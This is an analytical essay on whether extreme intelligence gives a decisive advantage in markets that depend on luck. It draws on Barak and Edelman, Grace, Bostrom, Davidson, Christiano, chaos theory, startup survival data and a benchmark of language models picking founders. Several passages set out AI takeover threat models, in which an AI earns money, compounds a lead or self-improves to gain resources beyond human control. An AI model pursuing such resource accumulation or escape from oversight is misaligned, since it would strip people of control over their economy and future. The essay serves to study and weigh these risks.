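# Does extreme intelligence give a decisive advantage in economic competition when markets depend on luck?

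## The question, and the argument that luck limits the advantage

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much a competitor could gain in business by reasoning far better than everyone else. This matters for AI safety because, in several accounts of how an AI system might escape human control, the system at some stage earns money and builds up more resources than people can match. Critics of those accounts reply that business success depends on fashion, accident, rivals' moves and customers' tastes, and that no amount of intelligence makes these things predictable. A *superior reasoner* is a competitor, human or artificial, that draws much better conclusions than its rivals from the same information. An example would be a clothing retailer that sees the same sales figures as every other retailer but predicts far better which coats will sell next winter. According to the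 critics, this retailer would earn somewhat more than its rivals but would still fail often.

### Two firms

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman proposed a thought experiment about two competing firms. One has a human chief executive, with AI systems as engineers and advisers. The other is run entirely by AI, including the chief executive's job. Barak and Edelman grant that AI will surpass people in software engineering, marketing and at least parts of scientific discovery. Both firms have those abilities, so any difference between them has to come from the chief executive's job, which is choosing a strategy.

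Barak and Edelman expect the all-AI firm to have little advantage, perhaps none. Their argument depends on how long it takes to find out whether a piece of work was good. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, and a choice of stocks for the coming week can be judged when the week ends. Nobody can judge a plan to raise a company's market value over ten years until most of the ten years have passed, and by then many other people will have acted in ways that are hard to predict. Over that long a period, they argue, forecasting error grows until the most elaborate analysis does no better than a rule of thumb, which a human can apply as well as a machine can.

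Barak and Edelman also look at who becomes a chief executive today. On the Swedish army's entrance tests, chief executives and politicians did not score highest among the elite occupations, although they earn more than engineers and doctors. If chief executives needed to process information fast, Barak and Edelman argue, companies would recruit them from the top thousandth of the population. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a board that wants charm, stamina, connections and intelligence in one person will end up with someone who is not the best at any of them, even if each matters a great deal. Human test scores are also a poor guide to how a mind well outside the human range would perform.

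Chess offers a partial test of the human-led firm. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program regularly beat programs alone. Barak and Edelman themselves note that major contests for such teams seem to have stopped after programs grew much stronger, presumably because the person no longer added anything. A participant in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group discussion, reported a match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by an older program (rated about 3050), lost 3.5 to 0.5 to a newer one (rated 3290). Naroditsky had the weaker program, so the score cannot isolate the human contribution, and chess, unlike business, has no customers. Still, the example suggests that a person's contribution to a human-AI team can shrink to nothing even while the person remains on the team.

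### Four grades of advantage

To say that the all-AI firm "wins" could mean at least four things, and some of the disagreement comes from running them together.

The most modest advantage is higher expected profit. The firm makes more than its rivals on average, though it may make less in any single year. For example, a café chain might keep seven cents of each dollar in sales while other chains keep five. A larger advantage is leadership of one market, such as selling more payroll software than anyone else. But the firm is still an ordinary company that has to buy electricity, obey courts and depend on suppliers.

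Outgrowing all rivals combined is a much larger step. A firm that produces one ten-thousandth of the world's output and grows by 30 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 per cent, would match the rest of the world combined in about forty years. Plenty of young companies grow by 30 per cent for a while, but keeping that up at such a size would be extraordinary. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson treats this kind of growth as a peaceful route to global dominance, mainly for countries. He considers it plausible but unlikely that a single company could do the same. The company would need a monopoly on the most advanced AI and then more than half of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital, all before rivals caught up or a government stepped in.

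Davidson starts from the highest grade of advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The advantages required change over time. A technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

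A *decisive advantage* is a broader notion than a decisive strategic advantage. It is a lead large and lasting enough that rivals cannot stop its holder from dominating a market or, in the strongest sense, the economy. A search engine that no competitor could displace at any level of spending would have a decisive advantage in the weaker, single-market sense. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) distinguishes a temporary head start, which rivals erode by imitating the leader, from a self-reinforcing lead that grows until the follower has no workable response.

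Arguments about AI catastrophe depend on the higher grades of advantage. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reconstructs those arguments and finds two ways in which superhuman AI might take control of the future. It might do so quickly, through extraordinary technology or rapid self-improvement, or gradually, because power and resources flow on average to whoever is more intelligent. Much of the gradual takeover would have to happen through markets, and higher profits or the leadership of one market would not be enough to complete it. Large corporations already have both, seek power, and pursue goals that differ from the public's, yet Grace observes that people do not generally regard them as a threat to human existence.

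Outcompeting the rest of the world is far harder than running a very good company. One estimate in *Superintelligence 7* is that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to do it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the project only a modest fraction of world output (a billion dollars times 10,000 is ten trillion). Another participant thought the requirement was too strict, because controlling the right fraction of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough.

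Modest grades of advantage still matter. Bostrom counts economic productivity among the "superpowers" of an AI trying to take control, and *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of that chapter, explains that the AI could use this skill to make money to spend on the takeover. Ordinary profits would be enough for that if what the AI needs is for sale. The EA Forum entry also notes that destruction may require far less than domination. So a proof that no AI could dominate the economy would rule out only one route to catastrophe.

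### The argument in four premises

The argument from luck joins claims that several writers make separately. Barak and Edelman come closest to holding all of them.

1. Market outcomes depend heavily on things that no competitor can foresee, including what customers will want.
2. Capable people with ordinary tools already foresee most of what anyone could foresee.
3. The small edge that remains does not add up to dominance.
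4. A superior reasoner has no other route to market dominance that escapes this limit.

Conclusion: extreme intelligence gives no decisive advantage in economic competition.

The conclusion needs every premise. An unpredictable market alone would not protect the human-led firm, because its rival might still foresee much more of what little is predictable. Roughly equal foresight would not protect it either if the rival could invent something that made the human-led firm's product worthless.

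Both sides largely accept Premise 1. *Luck* here means the part of an outcome that the competitor could neither foresee nor control, such as when a burst water main closes the street a month after a café opens. Barak and Edelman trace most of the unpredictability to long time spans and to the number of people whose choices interact. Their opponents agree that such events happen but deny that much follows from them.

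Premise 2 is more contentious. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend it most directly, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to far outperform people in relatively few real-world tasks. Chess is one of them, because it rewards very fast calculation, which they think most work does not. In many other tasks, they argue, people already perform close to the *irreducible error*, the forecasting error that remains however well anyone uses the available information. For example, a baker who makes the best possible use of the weather, the calendar and ten years of receipts might still misjudge the day's demand by twelve loaves. If the best bakers now miss by fourteen, their *headroom*, the gap between the best present performance and the best possible one, is two loaves.

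Narayanan and Kapoor name two areas in which they think AI has little room to outperform people: forecasting geopolitical events, and persuading people to act against their own interest. Neither is a business task, so applying the claim to product launches or pricing goes beyond what they wrote. They compare AI with trained people, ideally in teams and with simple automated tools, so an AI that beats the average person would not refute them.

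*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion from statistics. It models prediction as Bayesian updating, in which a predictor starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it as data come in. Such a predictor could improve in four ways: more accurate calculation, faster calculation, better starting probabilities or better data. But accuracy cannot improve once the calculation is perfect, and hardware limits speed. Reasoning cannot supply better starting probabilities, since by definition these are what the predictor believes before it has learned anything. That leaves better data, which have to come from the world. For example, a company cannot find out by reasoning alone whether people will pay for a new kind of razor; it has to ask them or try to sell them one.

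Scott Alexander and colleagues, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), accept that some error is irreducible but see no reason to think the limit lies where human performance stops. Evolution did not select people for forecasting scores, and they compare treating the best performer so far as the ceiling to clocking the fastest runner at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light. That seems right as a point of logic, but it does not establish how much room for improvement any given task has, and they grant that forecasting may have rather little. They also raise a difficulty that Benthall's analysis makes sharper. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, holds a few hundred million conversations a day, and they ask how efficiently a system would have to learn to draw useful social knowledge from them. If data are the bottleneck, the owner of such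 a stream has information that its rivals lack.

Grace lists small headroom as a possible gap in the case for AI risk, and imagines a world in which much better commercial decisions add only a little value because most products were already near their potential. But she guesses that headroom is large, and considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. She also makes an observation that weakens premise 2, particularly in business. Winning a contest depends on being better than the opponent, so a gain that is tiny in absolute terms can still decide who wins.

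Whether it is fatal depends on premise 3, and three more terms help to state what is at issue.

- An *edge* is the amount by which one competitor's expected result on a single decision exceeds its rivals'. If a supermarket earns an expected $1.02 from each dollar it spends on a promotion and its rivals earn $1.00, its edge is two cents.
- *Breadth* is the number of independent decisions over which a competitor can apply an edge. A film studio with eight releases a year has little, and an online shop that sets a million prices may have a great deal.
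- *Market selection* is the process by which competition moves wealth and market share towards some competitors and away from others. The better bakery keeps more of its takings and opens a second shop, and the worse one gives up its lease.

Premise 3 holds only if breadth is too small, or market selection too weak, for the edge to grow into dominance. Barak and Edelman describe the result as continued conflict in which every side uses advanced technology and no single system dominates. In Grace's version, firms surprise one another with new strategies for a few rounds, then rivals learn to recognise the strategies and competition settles again.

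Grace backs this with a wider claim, that intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI system may start without them. By the estimates she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only somewhat cleverer than their voters. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force, and elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. Grace also distinguishes the idea that whoever has more power now will tend to gain a still larger share from the idea that whoever has more intelligence now will end up with the larger share, even against an opponent who starts with more of everything else. She knows of no reason to expect the second.

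Of these, the wage figures come closest to a business test, and they fit a modest edge. They are weaker evidence on whether an edge accumulates, because they reflect what employers will pay for intelligence in people who mostly hold one job at a time and cannot copy themselves into a thousand. Grace uses chess to answer the objection that humans are too alike in ability for comparisons between them to reveal anything. About 2,000 points on the standard rating scale separate the best players from the worst, while perhaps 400 to 2,800 points separate amateur play from random moves, so human differences are not negligible, at least in chess. But the strongest chess programs are now far above the strongest people, and comparing people with one another could not have shown how far.

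Barak and Edelman's reasoning about time spans supports premise 4 less than it supports the other premises. It concerns strategy and doesn't cover technology, where they expect AI to be very good. A firm that halves the cost of a battery does not need to be unusually good at predicting taste. The thought experiment protects the human-led firm from such a rival by separately assuming that both firms' AI engineers are equally good.

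Grace states that assumption more generally, arguing that an AI agent should be compared with a person who has the latest tools, and that such a person improves as the tools do. An AI artist would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who had image generators too. If the remaining gap is small, trust may matter more, since people who cannot verify an AI system's values have a reason to hire someone else. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help.

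This argument depends on the tools being for sale. In Davidson's scenario for a company that outgrows the world, the company starts with a monopoly on frontier AI, so it controls nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality. A human chief executive with last year's AI engineers would be in a much worse position against that company than Barak and Edelman describe.

Bostrom rejects premise 4 outright. Besides economic productivity, his list of superpowers includes technology research, hacking, social manipulation, strategizing and improving one's own intelligence, and most of these do not depend on guessing what customers will buy. The AI Futures Project particularly emphasizes self-improvement. In 2025 it expected AI to enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years. The most important adopters in its scenario are the AI laboratories, the government and the military,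 and consumers play little part.

How fast such a loop would run is a dispute of its own. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by the system's resistance to improvement:

dI/dt = O / R

If the effort O rises in proportion to intelligence I and the resistance R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall shows that if resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, because the easy improvements are made first, intelligence grows only linearly. Bostrom gives no units for either quantity, so the equation cannot be used to tell which case applies.

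A competitor can become dominant without self-improvement or great foresight. Under *increasing returns*, being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. For example, buyers go to the online marketplace with the most sellers, and sellers go where the buyers are. Sytsma models two rival economies with advanced AI and finds that modest leads sometimes fade and sometimes compound into extreme dominance, depending on the strength of such feedback. Leads can compound without an intelligence explosion, when wider use of AI generates data that improve it or when profits pay for more computing hardware. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so its results are a possibility rather than a forecast. In *Superintelligence 7*, Christiano described a more abrupt scenario in which AI research capacity suddenly became the most important resource. A company with 0.01 per cent of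 the world's resources could then end up with 90 per cent of them, without having predicted any customer's behaviour. Christiano thought this was not too likely, and even less likely if people saw it coming.

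## Why some market outcomes cannot be foreseen

Premise 1 of the argument from luck is that market outcomes depend heavily on things no competitor can foresee. Competitors fail to foresee things for different reasons, and better reasoning helps with some of these much more than with others. A retailer might misjudge next winter's coat sales because it does not know that a rival is about to close forty shops, because a small accident in September changes the whole season, because competitors see its plans and copy them, or because the coat is so new that no past season offers any guide.

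### Missing information

The simplest reason for a bad forecast is that the forecaster lacked a relevant fact. To see how far reasoning can make up for this, call the outcome Y, the forecast g, and the best forecast that anyone could make from the same information f. The average squared error (E stands for "average") then splits in two:

E[(Y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + E[(Y − f)²]

The term with f − g measures how badly the forecaster used the information, and a perfect reasoner would bring it to zero. The term with Y − f is the irreducible error, which better reasoning cannot change.

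People can forecast with close to the irreducible error and still leave a rival room for a worthwhile gain. The bakers in the earlier example miss by fourteen loaves when the best possible forecast would miss by twelve. The gap looks small, but 14² − 12² is 52, and the square root of 52 is about seven, so their forecasts typically lie about seven loaves away from the best possible one. Random variation in demand hides most of this mistake, which adds only two loaves to their miss. A perfect forecaster would reduce the cost of misses by a seventh if that cost rises in proportion to the miss, and by about a quarter if it rises with the square of the miss.

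Forecast error is irreducible only relative to the information a forecaster has. Once the baker learns that the hotel next door is full on Saturday, the baker can remove some of that error. Benthall left open the possibility of improving forecasts with better data like this, but more data don't always help. Data from a biased sample can make a forecast worse even when the calculation is flawless, as when a streaming service surveys only its subscribers to find out why other people don't subscribe. Good data may also become more expensive once a company has used up the cheap sources, so the advantage may go to whichever competitor has more customers or a bigger research budget. A superior reasoner could help by working out which data are worth buying.

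The limit of prediction also depends on who is predicting. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, gives the example of weather forecasting, which relied mostly on guesswork until modern meteorology gave forecasters reliable signs to look for. A more capable predictor could make similar progress in fields that people now consider hopeless, and Sotala suggests the behaviour of individuals as one. Software has already produced personality profiles from people's Facebook "likes" that were slightly more accurate than profiles by their friends, though knowing someone's personality is far from enough to predict what they will buy.

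Some outcomes seem unpredictable only because people haven't learned to predict them. Sotala reproduces a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which accountants, insurance analysts and weather forecasters perform well, while stockbrokers and personnel selectors perform badly. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon finds out whether the forecast was right. In fields without such feedback, people with long experience may be little better than novices. This suggests that predictions in those fields could improve, but an AI system would need feedback too, and a company that launches one product a year gets it slowly.

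### Small differences that grow

A system is chaotic when small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos puts a ceiling on some abilities, even for a mind with unlimited memory and computing power. The paper responds to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future because it knew every force and the position of every object at one instant. It points out that in a chaotic system, approximate knowledge of the present does not give even approximate knowledge of the distant future. Knowledge of the present is always approximate because instruments have finite precision. Calculations also introduce small errors, and outside events intrude. Even atomic-scale uncertainty, which physics guarantees, can grow until it affects objects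 of everyday size. Simulations of the atmosphere, for example, predict the weather fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the historical climate.

Supply chains may behave in a similar way. *Chaos Theory and Strategy* (1994) applies the idea to a simulated computer manufacturer, its suppliers and its market, and shows how managers might underestimate the costs of producing internationally. Small causes could matter in such a business. For example, a container that missed its ship by an hour might arrive two weeks late, after a rival had taken the shelf space.

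Better measurement helps, but Heninger and Johnson note that the returns are only logarithmic. Suppose the error in a sales forecast doubles every month, and a planner cannot use a forecast with an error above 32 per cent. Starting from an error of 1 per cent, the forecast stays useful for five months. Making the starting data ten times as precise adds about 3.3 months, and another tenfold improvement adds the same again. In general, if the starting error is ε and the largest tolerable error is M, the useful life of the forecast is

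T = log₂(M / ε) doubling times

When a system is chaotic, better data extends the forecast a little, but each extension is much harder to achieve than the last. Better reasoning helps only by making fuller use of the data, and beyond some date neither helps. Even a slightly longer forecast can be very valuable. If a clothing factory needs seven months' notice, a company that can forecast eight months ahead has a great advantage over one that can forecast only five.

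Chaos also leaves some things predictable. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next July, but an ice-cream maker mainly needs to know what Julys are usually like. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding them. In harder cases, the statistics themselves change unpredictably, or the system can settle into any one of several quite different patterns depending on how it started. A superintelligence might still find patterns people have missed, but it could not recover the information chaos has destroyed.

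The strict results concern things like fluids, and it is less certain how much of this applies to markets. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a wiki page from AI Impacts, the research group that also published Heninger and Johnson's essay, says markets are probably chaotic to some extent because many people interact in them in complicated ways. It also reports that chaos in networks of neurons typically takes hold in less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even a perfect copy of it would soon behave differently from the original. People are still predictable in many ways, as AI Impacts acknowledges. For example, a supermarket can order the right amount of milk without knowing which customers will come in on Tuesday.

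### Rivals who react

Competitors react to one another's plans, so a market forecast, unlike a weather forecast, can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hotel chain discovers that it can charge 20 per cent more during a trade fair. Other property owners notice and convert offices into hotel rooms, and the following year the extra profit is gone. AI Impacts suggests that markets are better described as "anti-inductive" than as chaotic, since people have an incentive to look for patterns and respond to them.

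More data about the past may not help much here, because it shows how rivals behaved before they noticed the pattern. Better reasoning can help a good deal, since a superior reasoner might foresee how rivals will react once they notice it, and perhaps how others will respond to that reaction. It only has to foresee this better than its opponents do.

Acting at random is a defence against any opponent, however clever. If a supermarket sets the dates of its sales by rolling dice, its rivals cannot predict them. Similarly, someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random, with equal chances for each move, will break even on average against anybody. But few important business decisions are suited to random choice. A company that chose its factory sites by rolling dice would give up all the profit that comes from choosing them well.

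### Outcomes with no known odds

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly how many will, and can budget for the breakage. The companies that first sold home computers in the 1970s had no comparable record of past cases. No calculation gives reliable odds for an event without a series of similar events to draw on, and older data may not contain any. A company can create new data by putting a trial product on sale. A good reasoner can also notice which old cases resemble the new one, and choose a plan that does tolerably well whatever happens.

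Knight's own theory of profit poses a problem for the argument from luck. When everyone can calculate a risk, competition turns it into an ordinary cost, and nobody earns extra profit by bearing it. Profit comes from uncertainty, and it goes to those whose judgement about the uncertain cases turns out to be right. If so, superior judgement would earn the most in highly uncertain markets, provided that some people can judge such cases better than others, as Knight thought they could. In any single case, however, good judgement cannot be distinguished from a lucky guess.

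Sotala draws on an argument by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner that the consequences of a shock may be much easier to predict than the shock itself. The best forecasters in the large forecasting contests Tetlock ran showed no ability to predict shocks like the attacks of September 2001. But some consequences can be worked out once a shock has happened. No car maker can foresee when a supplier's factory will burn down, for example, but the first to work out which parts will run short can still buy them before the price rises.

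### How far ahead skill pays

All of these difficulties get worse as a forecast reaches further ahead. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, sketch a curve of how much skill it takes to predict about as well as possible at each time horizon. The curve starts low, because a shop can predict tomorrow's milk sales from today's. It rises for medium-term forecasts, where a fashion company planning next season can use all the data and analysis it can get. Then it falls again, because beyond some point the best anyone can do is apply a simple rule, such as assuming the economy will grow at its usual rate.

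The curve is a rough sketch that isn't based on measurements, but Barak and Edelman think weather and macroeconomic forecasting fit the pattern. They also quote Tetlock's advice to forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and those that nobody can answer, and to work on the ones in between.

They use the curve to argue against a particular picture of the AI chief executive, in which it pursues a strategy like a queen sacrifice in chess, justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. By contrast, if an AI adviser recommended selling a product at a loss to gain market share, people could follow the reasoning. Unpredictability is bad for a plan that relies on such a tree. If the plan depends on ten guesses about other people, each 90 per cent likely to be right, all ten will be right only 35 per cent of the time, so a simpler plan would probably be better.

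But by the same arithmetic, the ten-guess plan works 60 per cent of the time for a reasoner whose guesses are right 95 per cent of the time. With twenty guesses, the success rate is 36 per cent for this reasoner and 12 per cent for the weaker one. Longer plans are less likely to work for everybody, but they increase the better guesser's relative advantage. Barak and Edelman therefore also need to claim that, at long range, nobody can guess much better than anyone else.

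AI Impacts thinks their argument is partly right but needs correcting. At long range, each additional bit of intelligence brings less benefit, but doing as well as possible can still take as much skill, because it is difficult to find good rules of thumb and know when to use them. The difficulty of a prediction also depends on more than how far ahead it looks, since some systems are far more chaotic than others. For example, a pension company can estimate the number of 60-year-olds in 2045 more reliably than a record company can pick next month's hit. AI Impacts concludes that a superintelligence's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but that the argument does not show that it is close to zero.

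The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised a deeper objection, that Barak and Edelman misapply chaos theory. In many chaotic systems, the range of possible states is bounded and the system settles into a fixed distribution over those states wherever it started, so information about the starting point disappears. Knowing today's temperature in Paris, for instance, does not improve a forecast for a day three years from now that already accounts for the time of year. But Kosoy argued that resources and technology have no upper bound on any scale that matters here. Economic output and technology have kept advancing for a long time without settling into a fixed distribution.

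Barak replied that one can separate the future into a predictable trend and a chaotic remainder. The trend keeps moving, but a fairly simple rule approximates it best, and over long periods the remainder is just noise. Complicated rules are generally more sensitive to noise than simple ones, so Barak argued that the simple part determines how accurate a forecast is in the long run.

This is a reasonable answer about predicting growth, but it does not address causing it. A simple rule might predict the price of solar panels in 2035 as well as any genius could, but a company could not use that rule to work out how to make a cheaper panel. A company that does work this out may keep much of the gain and can then invest it, and chaos theory does not require that company to fall back to the average.

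### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger and Johnson studied prediction because they expected a superintelligence to have an unusually large advantage there. A common reply is that an actor who can steer a system has less need to predict it. AI Impacts uses pinball to illustrate chaos, since no player, however intelligent, can plan a shot that depends on more than a few bounces. It adds that a machine could still outplay people by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. City planners similarly try to keep traffic flowing smoothly so they never have to forecast a chaotic jam.

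Businesses can cope in many ways with what they cannot predict. A clothing maker that cannot foresee which colour will sell can knit its jumpers in undyed wool and dye them after the first week's sales. An airline that cannot predict the price of fuel can sign a contract that fixes it. A company can also revise its ten-year plan every quarter, which replaces one hopeless forecast with forty shorter ones, many of them short enough that Barak and Edelman agree skill helps.

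This weakens the step from "nobody can predict the next ten years" to "a superior reasoner would be no better at running a company for ten years", but it doesn't remove the limit altogether. Steering a chaotic system takes constant correction, because the uncertainty starts to grow again as soon as the corrections stop. AI Impacts makes this point about the weather, which people can influence somewhat by seeding clouds but could control only by adjusting their efforts every day. Competitors are also steering, often in the opposite direction, and they can sign fuel contracts too. Some decisions, such as spending five years building a chip factory, allow little correction if the forecast behind them was wrong.

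### Headroom, skill and luck

How much this protects ordinary competitors depends on their headroom, the room left to improve on their performance. Grace sorts tasks by how much headroom people probably have. They have little at solving a Rubik's cube, which they can already do almost perfectly, and little where they already get most of the value. Grace's example is the fork, which is perhaps 95 per cent as good as it can be, so a machine that improved forks twice as fast as human designers still could not make a fork twice as good. In other tasks, chaos or the number of calculations required may put better performance out of reach.

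Grace expects more room for improvement where performance depends on the speed of thinking, where theory shows that the best possible performance is far above anything yet seen, and where people rely on clumsy methods. As an example of a clumsy method, Grace cites thinking about macroeconomics with intuitions that seem to come from dealing with water.

One company may face all of these cases. A furniture maker might gain little from improving the shape of its chairs further and nothing from trying to guess which wood will be fashionable in 2040, but gain a lot from repricing its whole catalogue within an hour of a change in timber prices.

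A simple model shows how luck affects a contest between two competitors. Let each competitor's result be the sum of its skill and its luck:

outcome = skill + luck

Each competitor's luck is an independent draw from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If one competitor leads a rival by Δ in skill, it loses only when the rival's luck exceeds its own by more than Δ. The difference between two such draws has a standard deviation of σ√2, so the chance of beating the rival is

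P = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ, the normal distribution function, gives the probability that a draw falls below a given number of standard deviations. The last column of the table extends the model to a market with 99 equally skilled rivals, and gives the leader's chance of finishing ahead of all of them.

| Lead in skill (Δ) | Spread of luck (σ) | Chance of beating one rival | Chance of beating all 99 |
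|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 76% | 8% |
| 1 | 3 | 59% | 2% |
| 10 | 3 | 99% | 78% |

If the spread of luck triples, a clear favourite's chance of winning falls to not much better than even. A small lead helps even less against 99 rivals, since one of them will usually have a very good year. (With no lead, the chance of finishing first would be 1 per cent.) But a lead of 10 overcomes the same amount of luck that nearly cancelled a lead of 1, and a competitor with a lead of 20 would beat all 99 rivals practically every time.

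Luck that affects every firm equally does not change who wins. If half of the variance in each firm's luck came from a shared cause, such as a recession, the better firm's chance of winning would rise from the 59 per cent in the table to 63 per cent. The better firm can therefore have a good chance of winning even when the market as a whole is very hard to forecast.

Noise alone does not limit the advantage skill can give, because for any σ, a large enough Δ will overcome it. The argument from luck therefore also needs a limit on Δ, which premise 2 is supposed to supply. If capable people already forecast almost as well as anyone could, a superior reasoner can forecast only slightly better than they do. But this limit applies only to forecasting, and not to other skills such as making the coat at a lower cost.

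## How much of business success is luck

Most new businesses close within ten years, sometimes because the idea was bad or the owner could not keep accounts. Writers who think that markets depend on luck often start from this closure rate. But Premise 1 is about things no competitor can foresee, so it matters how many failures and successes someone could have predicted.

### How long new businesses last

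The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts how many of each year's new workplaces are still open each following March. According to *22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year*, an analysis of these data by the online loan marketplace LendingTree, 22.1 per cent of the workplaces that opened in the year to March 2024 had closed by March 2025. In older groups, 48.6 per cent had closed within five years and 65.3 per cent within ten. In Florida, fewer than half of the 75,380 workplaces that opened in the year to March 2021 were still open in March 2026, according to WFTV's *Florida private-sector business survival rate falls to 45.2%* (2026).

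These rates are not unusual. Between 1994 and 2022, an average of 49.2 per cent of new workplaces survived for five years and 25.5 per cent for fifteen, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), a fact sheet from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy.

A business can close without failing. If a café chain replaces a branch with a bigger one nearby, the old branch counts as a closure, and an owner's retirement may count as one too. Megaw (2026) points out in *Oregon Has the Nation's Third-Lowest Startup Survival Rate* that existing companies open some of the new workplaces, so not all of them are startups.

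Even when a business really fails, the cause may not be bad luck. Half the candidates may fail a driving test, for example, without luck deciding who passes. Matt Schulz, LendingTree's chief consumer finance analyst, says that businesses often fail because their owners do not understand their market. If he is right, many failures are avoidable, but he does not test this explanation, which is easy to give once a business has closed.

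Anyone choosing an industry can look up some of the risk in advance. In the information industry, 28.4 per cent of new workplaces close in their first year, against 14.7 per cent in hotels and restaurants. Other risks are harder to foresee. Among mining, oil and gas workplaces that opened in 2013, the survival rate fell by 15.3 percentage points between 2015 and 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024). Oil prices had collapsed, and even a well-run drilling firm could do little about that.

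Businesses are less likely to close as they age. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, 69.5 per cent of workplaces that reach five years also reach ten, so about 7 per cent close each year over those five years, compared with 22 per cent in the first year. One explanation is that weak businesses close early. Suppose half of all new businesses are sound, with a 5 per cent chance of closing each year, and the other half are weak, with a 40 per cent chance. Then 22.5 per cent close in the first year, but only about 8 per cent of the survivors close in the sixth, because few of the weak ones remain.

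Luck alone could produce the same pattern. If every business were equally good and opened with three months' cash, a bad first year would put many of them out of business, while those that had a good first year would have savings to survive a bad one later. Survival figures fit both explanations, so they cannot show how much of success is luck.

### Picking winners in advance

A better test of luck's role is whether anyone can tell the successes from the failures beforehand. In 2011 the Nigerian government launched YouWiN!, a business-plan competition that drew almost 24,000 applicants and gave 1,200 winners an average of nearly $50,000 each. *Predicting entrepreneurial success is hard* (McKenzie and Sansone, 2019) compared three ways of predicting how the entrants would do: the judges' scores, simple statistical models and machine learning. The judges' scores did not correlate with survival,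 employment, sales or profits three years later. The entrepreneur's age, gender and ability, and the type of business, had some predictive power. Machine learning did not noticeably improve on this, and no method predicted the outcomes well.

The judges scored only people who had passed an earlier round, which made the candidates difficult to rank. Their scores for the business plans did not help to predict how the businesses would do, but this looks worse beside the large effect of prize money awarded at random. McKenzie's earlier paper on the competition, *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2017), reports that the organisers chose some of the winners by lottery from a pool of semi-finalists, and that winning raised a firm's chance of having ten or more workers by over 20 percentage points.

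Experts are better at predicting which new ventures will succeed in some industries than in others. A mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sends short descriptions of new ventures to experienced entrepreneurs, executives and investors, who say which ones they would like to help. In *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020), Erin Scott, Pian Shu and Roman Lubynsky tested whether this interest predicted which ventures would bring a product to market. It did in fields that rely heavily on research and development, such as the life sciences, but not in other fields, such as consumer websites.

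A likely reason is that an expert can judge from a paragraph whether a medical device would solve a known problem, but not whether teenagers will like an app. If so, premise 1 is strongest for products that depend on taste. A superior reasoner can avoid those products and look for markets where good judgement makes a difference, and there seem to be some.

### Language models as venture capitalists

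Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, try to predict which founders will succeed. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this as well as they do. It used the career histories of 9,000 founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018, with names, places and dates removed. Each model was given a founder's education, earlier jobs and earlier companies, and the new company's industry, and had to predict whether the founder would succeed.

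A company counted as a success if it was sold or listed on the stock market at a value of more than $500 million, or if it raised more than $500 million in funding. It counted as a failure if it started with between $100,000 and $4 million and, after eight years, had not been sold, listed or raised substantial further funding. In the dataset, 9 per cent of founders succeeded, compared with 1.9 per cent of startups in general, so the last column of the table compares each predictor with the success rate in its own population.

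| Who picked | Picks that succeeded | Successes found | Improvement on picking at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator (a startup accelerator) | 3.2% | not measured | 1.7 times |
| Top-tier venture capital firms | 5.6% | not measured | 2.9 times |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 1.4 times |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 3.2 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 6.6 times |

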